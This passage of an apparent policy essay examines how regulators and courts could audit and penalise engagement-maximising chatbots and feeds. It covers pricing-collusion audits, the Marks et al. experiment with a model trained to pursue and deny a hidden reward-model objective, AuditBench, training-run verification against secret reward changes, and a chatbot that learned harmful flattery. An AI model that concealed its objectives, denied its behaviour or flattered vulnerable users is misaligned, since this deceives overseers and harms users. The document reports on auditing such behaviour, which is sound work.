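A simpler measure compares Seller 1's earnings with those from the best single price, but it misses some collusion. For example, she might recognise customers who value both products at 50p or less, and charge them 30p and everyone else 66p, the same as Seller 2. No single price would have earned her more, so the simpler measure shows no regret. Calibrated regret does detect the collusion, because it is calculated separately for the occasions when she charged 66p, and 60p would have earned her more on those.

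For every round, the seller must give the regulator the price she charged, the quantity she sold, and the probability with which her software chose each possible price. The regulator uses the probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If the software picks 50p one time in a hundred, the regulator counts each sale at 50p a hundred times. The software must therefore try every price occasionally, including bad ones. The seller can keep her code secret, and the regulator needs only a plausible range for her costs.

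The weak point is the amount of data. The test adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, and the seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target. The margin is

k × p × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T),

where k is the number of price levels, p the highest price, π the lowest probability the software gives to any price, α the accepted chance of error and T the number of rounds.

With ten price levels up to 100p, π at 1 per cent and α at 5 per cent, the target has to be about 0.25p to catch Seller 1. The margin alone exceeds twice that target for about the first 680 billion rounds, so even an honest seller could not pass before then. With a target of 5p, the minimum falls to 1.7 billion rounds, but Seller 1 could pass while colluding. Hartline and colleagues name a test that needs less data as a goal for future work. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) nevertheless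 recommends the approach to regulators because it leaves sellers free to choose their software.

Passing the audit proves only that the seller's prices made sense for some cost in the plausible range. If the regulator accepts that Seller 1's product might cost 26p, then 60p is her best response to a rival's price of 66p, and she passes with no regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same weakness in simulations of learning programs that had settled on high prices. The programs failed the audit when the range of plausible costs was narrow but passed when it was wide. The researchers recommend that regulators also investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry.

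Their refined test doesn't require the seller to try every price. For prices she never used, it assumes the highest regret the data allow, and she passes if even that is low. This helps a seller who always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. The result still applies to only one period of trading, and the same software could collude in the next.

Sellers may also be able to coordinate in ways that no single seller's records reveal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that they can link the timing of their prices while each seller's own prices, taken alone, look just as they would under competition. Neither tests of price levels nor the regret test would then detect the coordination.

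*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) examines the software's responses instead. An auditor freezes the pricing programs, records what each would charge after every combination of recent prices, and draws the results as a network of arrows. When programs punish a rival's price cut and then return to high prices, many paths in the network run through the same point. In simulations, two measures of this pattern were strongly correlated with excess profits. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its method depends on having few enough situations to check them all, which is not the case for a chatbot.

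A regulator could adapt the regret test to a companion chatbot by replacing profit with ratings. If the chatbot gives reply B, the unfinished story rated 6, to 73 per cent of sleepless users who could have had reply A, rated 8, its regret averages about 1.5 points per user. But to supply the data, the chatbot would have to try every kind of reply occasionally. These trials could seriously harm a lonely or suicidal user, whereas a shop testing prices risks a little profit.

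### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors can find an objective that a model conceals. They trained a language model on invented documents claiming that reward models have about fifty strange preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to satisfy some of these preferences and to deny doing so. The model also began to satisfy preferences it had only read about in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

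Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three of them had its training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. All three found the hidden objective by combining searches of the data, unusual prompts and tools for detecting meaningful patterns inside the network. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

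The experiment involved only four teams and one model, and the task was unusually easy in one respect, because the training data included documents describing the odd preferences. A company could reward its chatbot for minutes of use without training it on any text that mentions this reward. Even so, the experiment suggests that a regulator should ask for training data as well as access to the chatbot.

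Later work has automated the auditor. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, rising to 42 per cent when a system pooled many parallel investigations. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user. Its automated investigator did best with tools that only question the model, which weakens the case for inspecting the network's interior, though not for reading the training data. Finding a hidden objective is good evidence against a company, but these success rates are too low for an unsuccessful search to do much to clear it.

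### Proving how a model was trained

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the training run itself. The chips that train a model would regularly record a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The company would keep the data, the program and saved copies of the model. An inspector could pick a stretch of the run, repeat it from the saved copy, and check that the result matches the next fingerprint. Governments would also track the chips, so that a company could not train on unrecorded ones.

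Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches, and the company secretly set b at 0.2 in 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 20 randomly chosen stretches has a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 50, and with 60 stretches the chance rises to 96 per cent. She does not need to repeat the whole run, which could cost as much as the original.

Different chips round numbers differently, so an honest repeat may not match exactly, and allowing for small differences makes some cheating possible. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that recording certain rounding decisions can make repeats match exactly across three types of chip, but the largest language model they tested was GPT-2, with about 117 million parameters. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed checks on whether a company has declared its real training data, partly by relying on the fact that models briefly remember recent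 examples better. Their checks caught the known methods of cheating but might miss new ones.

Cryptographers are working on ways to prove how a model was trained without revealing anything else about the data or the model. In 2024 a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove that a single training step was done correctly for a network of 10 million parameters. Chatbots have thousands of times as many parameters and take many steps to train, so such proofs are far from practical for them.

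Checking only the reward should take less computation. The inspector could use the declared reward model to rescore stored replies from the run, then compare the results with the recorded scores. She would still have to repeat some stretches of training to confirm that it used those scores. None of these methods tests whether the declared reward is harmless, so the proof will succeed even if the company truthfully declares a reward model that learned to favour unfinished stories.

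### Audits required by law

California's SB 1119 requires operators that let children use their companion chatbots to hire an independent auditor. According to GovBuddy's copy of the bill, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's public launch, whichever is later, and another is due every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

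The auditor is entitled to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. The operator may require her to read it on site without taking notes, but must keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. The law does not mention reward functions, so her right to see them depends on what she has to check.

Her best argument comes from the clause that limits the use of children's personal information. She can hardly confirm that the operator obeys it without learning whether records of how long children talk went into the reward. The duty to prevent excessive flattery gives her a weaker argument, because the operator could say that tests of the finished chatbot are enough. The operator could also argue that "documentation" means written descriptions, not the code or the reward model.

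An earlier version of the bill would have required the state's attorney general to set procedures for these audits, according to an analysis on the California Legislature's website. The enacted text leaves this out, so auditors and operators will have to settle the procedures themselves unless other rules do. In the same week, Governor Newsom signed another law creating a registry of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the businesses they audit, according to Mondaq.

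Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits from 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act.

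These auditors check whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A reward for keeping people talking would normally fall outside the audit. An auditor could reasonably ask for reward functions if the plan made a promise about them, for example that no reward would encourage a model to evade human control. But the developer writes the plan, and the act does not require it to cover rewards.

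### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, is the most advanced. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

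This goes well beyond earlier reviews. METR (2025) reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risks, relying partly on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews that Anthropic supplied.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Reward functions are not on that list, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators may observe training and examine how the company builds its models. METR's plan for investigating incidents includes studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR can therefore probably see Anthropic's reward functions, although the reported conditions do not explicitly guarantee this. Without customer data, its staff could read the weight on a term in a reward function but might be unable to check how that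 term affects real users. Anthropic could also try to withhold the design of a reward model by treating it as part of the model architecture.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

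Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Bank inspectors, however, work for a public authority, and the bank cannot choose or remove them. Anthropic chose METR and set the limits on its access. It also pays another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

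The companies' concern about secrecy has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A legislature could require evaluators to meet security standards and give them a right to inspect reward functions. Companies now grant access voluntarily, so a company that began to reward minutes of use could end its evaluators' access before they found out.

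## Lawsuits, penalties and constitutional limits

A company can end a voluntary evaluator's access, but it cannot lawfully ignore a court's order to hand over documents. A court can also examine a reward function without a statute on reward functions. Americans have already used ordinary negligence and deception law to sue software companies over the incentives in their products.

### A reward for driving fast

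On 28 May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Minutes earlier, one of them had opened the photo and video sharing app Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which adds the user's speed to a picture. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker. Judge Wardlaw of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) that Snapchat gave users trophies, streaks and other recognition without telling them how to earn these. Many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn a reward.

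The parents argued that Snap knew, or should have known, that its users believed there was such a rule, from news articles, a petition, at least three accidents and another lawsuit. They did not claim that Snap had written one. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings did not work.

The plaintiffs claimed negligent design. A manufacturer must take reasonable care to keep its product from creating an unreasonable risk, and courts weigh the foreseeable harm against the product's usefulness. Snap relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, and the trial court dismissed the case on that ground.

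The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal. Wardlaw reasoned that the duty to design a safe product has nothing to do with publishing, since Snap could have met it without altering anything its users posted. She also said the parents could not blame Snap for showing the young men other users' pictures of dangerous speeding, even if those pictures had encouraged them. EFF, a digital-rights group, stresses this limit and distinguishes the case from suits that blame a website's design for harm caused by other users' posts.

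At that stage the court had to assume that the parents' account was true, so its ruling did not find Snap negligent. The court also left open whether the filter had caused the crash and whether California or Wisconsin law applied.

A companion chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker would have more trouble than Snap attributing the harm to other people's content. Causation could be harder for the user to prove. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose the sleepless user sues because the chatbot gave her reply B, the unfinished story. With no reward for minutes, the chatbot would still have given B in 27 per cent of such conversations. The table shows how many of the unfinished stories are due only to b, the weight on minutes, under the same assumptions as before.

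| b | Share of B after training | Portion of those replies due to b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 63% |

At 0.2 she could show that the reward probably caused the reply. She would still have to prove that the reply made her lose sleep and that the lost sleep harmed her. At 0.1 neither she nor any other user could show that the reward probably caused the reply they received, even though it produced nearly half of the unfinished stories sent to users. A state that sues over the company's conduct towards all its users avoids this problem.

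### The states' case against Meta

In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in federal court. Their case resembled a challenge to the objective of Meta's algorithms. According to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023), Virginia's attorney general alleged that the algorithms purposely pushed users down "rabbit holes" to maximise engagement, and that Meta's features exploited weaknesses in young people's developing brains. The states also accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta denied the allegations.

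In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed most of the lawsuit against Meta to proceed but held that Section 230 barred some of the claims about features. According to a statement from the Washington State Attorney General, *AG Ferguson statement on defeating Meta's attempt to dismiss his lawsuit*, she dismissed the claims about the way Meta's algorithms served content to young users, endless scrolling and autoplay, notifications, and counts of "likes". She kept the claims about filters that alter a user's appearance, features that made it harder to limit time spent, and Instagram's option to have several accounts, as well as the claims that Meta had deceived people and failed to warn them.

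Meta appealed, citing Section 230. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 10 August 2026 and refused to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The trial began on 18 August, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the sum as "up to $17 billion" over ten years, while press reports put it at $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. EPIC notes that roughly 30 per cent depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting matching restrictions and payments, which leaves about $12 billion guaranteed. The settlement also needs the court's approval. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states and Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to find it fair and reasonable,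 after more than two years of talks.

Some of the terms also depend on Meta's competitors:

| Term for users under 18 | At first | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can lift these limits. The arrangement addresses the risk that a company that restrains itself will lose users to one that does not. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told NPR that success depended on all other platforms following Meta's lead (*Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). He had reason to want them to follow, even at a price of $5 billion, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise open TikTok.

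None of the settlement terms that California lists prohibits Meta from ranking posts by predicted engagement. The closest term lets users under 18 switch to a feed that no algorithm personalises, and lets parents make that feed the default. Otherwise, teenagers get a personalised feed, and Meta can still choose what the algorithm maximises. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), by the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, argues that Meta still has a reason to capture young people's attention because it sells that attention to advertisers.

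Still, the states got more by bargaining than the judge's ruling on features would suggest. Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers, mute notifications at night and during school hours, and let teenagers turn autoplay off, although the judge had dismissed the claims about all three. It also accepted an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", who may take concerns to the attorneys general. The auditor could presumably ask what the feed maximises for a fifteen-year-old. The audits last five years, half as long as the payments.

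### Intent without a mind

The states relied on internal documents to show what Meta knew. A lawsuit over a trained system also raises the question of whether anyone chose the behaviour that caused the harm.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems lack intentions, courts should judge their conduct by objective standards, such as whether the people who designed or used the system took reasonable care to reduce the risk. Where a legal rule requires intent, the law could presume that the system intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Otherwise, a company could escape the rule by giving the work to software. The people and companies behind the system would still be responsible.

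*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) focuses on the choices designers make when they build an algorithm. A manager who rejects a job applicant can give a false reason and may not know the true one, but someone who builds a hiring program has to choose what it predicts, which data it uses and how to train it. If the law makes the company keep records of these choices, a court can examine them, rerun the program with different inputs, and treat the recorded objective as evidence of what the designer wanted.

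These positions conflict less than they appear to, because one concerns how to judge a system's conduct and the other concerns how to prove a person's choice. They lead to different results when an objective that seems harmless produces harmful conduct. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot rewarded for a thumbs-up learned to give harmful encouragement to the most vulnerable 2 per cent of its simulated users. A court that looked for intent in the recorded objective would find only a wish to please users. A court following Ayres and Balkin's approach would ask whether a careful company would have foreseen the danger and tested for it. A company could hardly call the danger unforeseeable after that experiment was published.

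The record matters more where the law depends on purpose, as it does under Oregon's rule on compliments to children. Records can also affect the size of an award, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than carelessness. A company that raised b after its own tests showed children losing sleep would be worse off than one that never ran them. That gives companies a reason not to test, unless the law also treats failing to test as negligent, as Ayres and Balkin's approach would allow.

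### What the penalties add up to

A penalty deters a company only if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain. Suppose a company expects an extra $2 million from rewarding minutes of use. It has 100,000 users under 18 and a worldwide turnover of $100 million. A regulator has a one in ten chance of catching it, and one child in a thousand sues and wins, each over a single violation.

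| Sanction | Maximum | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2026 measures on AI companions | 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) | $2,800 |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | €35 million (about $40 million) | $4 million |
| Private claims at $1,000 per violation | $1,000 for each successful child | $100,000 |
| California's AB 2 | $1 million per child | $100 million |

If detection were certain, the European fine would deter this company but the Chinese fine would not. Before imposing the European fine, however, a regulator would have to prove manipulation and significant harm. For small and medium-sized companies, the European fine is capped at the lower of €35 million and 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €350,000.

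California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 allow an injured person to claim $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a hundred children won their cases and each proved fifty violations instead of one, the cost would rise from $100,000 to $5 million. Washington enforces its chatbot law through its consumer protection act, which lets private people sue only for injury to their business or property. A parent could recover money that a chatbot had persuaded a child to hand over, but probably could not recover damages for lost sleep.

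AB 2, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 with the laws on chatbots and feeds, has by far the largest effect in the table. It covers large social media platforms, so it would not apply to this company. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that these platforms risk up to $1 million per child if found negligent in harming children. Since the law punishes negligence, a platform cannot comply just by removing listed features. It has to examine how its ranking affects children, which brings the law closer to a rule on the objective. Each child's case would presumably still raise the question of whether the platform caused the harm, and a platform facing such sums will contest it.

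### When a fine becomes a price

A fine works like a price when a company can predict it, pay it and carry on as before. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a similar effect among parents. When six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see lateness as a service they could buy.

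Treating a penalty as a price is acceptable when a regulator can measure the harm and set the charge to match, as with a charge on minutes of late-night use. It is a poor way to deal with a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because no company should be able to pay to let that continue.

In a longer version of its statement, the Center for Digital Democracy (2026) calculates that Meta will pay about $1.7 billion a year, roughly ten days' profit. The fact that the sum is fixed may matter more than its size. Meta owes the same amount whether teenagers spend more or less time on Instagram next year, so the payments give it no reason to change what its feed maximises. Any deterrence has to come from fear of the next lawsuit. Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026) takes the settlement as proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". Meta did agree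 to changes it had resisted for years, but the money was not the only pressure, because the company settled during a trial and shortly before California's legislature acted.

An order to change the system works better than a fine when the harm is continuing and the court cannot estimate the company's gain. It also works on companies that fines cannot deter because they are too rich to notice or too poor to pay. American regulators have already used one such remedy. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled charges that its app for children had collected data without parents' consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. Losing a trained model may hurt a company more than the fine, and it removes the benefit the company gained from its conduct.

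An order about a chatbot would have to cover the trained model as well as the reward. If a company sets b to zero but does not retrain, the chatbot will still give reply B in 73 per cent of cases, because its weights have not changed. The court could order the company to retrain from a version saved before the term for minutes was added to the reward, and to show by testing that the chatbot no longer favours reply B. It could also impose daily penalties to discourage delay.

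Such orders also have an advantage over statutes, because if the company switched from rewarding minutes to rewarding return visits, the judge could amend that company's order without waiting for a legislature. But an order that describes the reward too loosely is hard to enforce, and one that prescribes every weight would leave the court designing the reward. Since judges are not engineers, they would depend on an auditor who can read the training records.

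### Whether an objective is speech

American companies can also argue that the Constitution protects their choice of objective. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts have applied it to newspapers' choice of articles and to video games.

Courts review a law more strictly when it targets the content of speech. Such a law usually has to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass this test. A law that burdens speech without regard to its message only has to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

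The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a trade association challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform expresses anything through an algorithm that simply shows users what they will probably like.

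A feed trained purely for engagement falls into the category the court left open. Platforms argue that choosing what will interest a reader is what editors have always done. A Meta spokesman told CBS News that personalisation also helps the company deliver content suited to a teenager's age. Trade groups object, according to Mondaq, that a state cannot gain the power to regulate access to speech by calling the speech addictive. States reply that they are regulating the design of a product, and that maximising minutes involves no judgment about the content shown. Both arguments have some force, because a magazine editor who prints whatever sells is protected, but that editor has also read the articles.

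In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block the part of California's earlier feed law, SB 976, that forbids platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The same trade association, NetChoice, could not show that the restriction was unconstitutional in most of its applications. It also could not argue the point on behalf of its members, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. The court did block the requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which it considered a restriction on content. Meta has since agreed to hide those counts in its settlement with the states, though a legislature may be unable to require this.

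Two months later Meta brought its own challenge to the restrictions on personalised feeds in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). A company that sues this way has to give evidence of what its feed rewards to establish that the feed expresses its own judgement. The more the ranking follows standards about content, such as a penalty for bullying, the stronger the company's claim under *Moody*. Records showing that predicted engagement outweighs everything else would help the state, and could also help plaintiffs in the next negligence case.

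A further question is whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, ruled on a lawsuit by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. Conway declined at that stage to hold that they were speech, and she let claims about defects in the app's design proceed. Her ruling was a trial court's preliminary decision and does not bind other courts.

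Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech because no person means to communicate what it happens to write. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reach the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They rely partly on users' rights to receive information and to use software to create their own speech. On that view, users have an interest in receiving a chatbot's output even if the chatbot has no interest in speaking.

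The form of a law could therefore decide whether it survives. California's SB 1119 requires measures against flattery and against replies that discourage a child from taking a break. A court must look at what the chatbot said to apply these rules, so a company can argue that they restrict content. A law that set b to zero would apply equally to a bedtime story, a political argument and a Spanish lesson. If a court thought this law restricted speech at all, it would be more likely to apply the more lenient review. A company could respond that the law's purpose is still related to speech, because the state wants the chatbot to be less engaging on account of how its words affect listeners. No legislature has passed such a law, so no court has had to choose between these arguments.

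### Federal law and the states

A state law that satisfies the First Amendment can still fail if it conflicts with a federal law such as Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state laws. Companies' two main defences are now in tension, because a feed that is the platform's own expression is harder to describe as information that somebody else provided. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* when it held, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from a claim that its algorithm had recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. In February 2025, in *M.P. v. Meta*, the appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 did bar claims over Facebook's ranking of extremist posts. Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the conflict, the same ranking objective can expose a platform to a trial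 in Pennsylvania but not in Virginia.

Congress could also override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. In the same order, Trump asked advisers to draft federal legislation that would replace many state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. Under such legislation, state rules on how companies may train chatbots for children would be more likely to survive than the same rules for adults.
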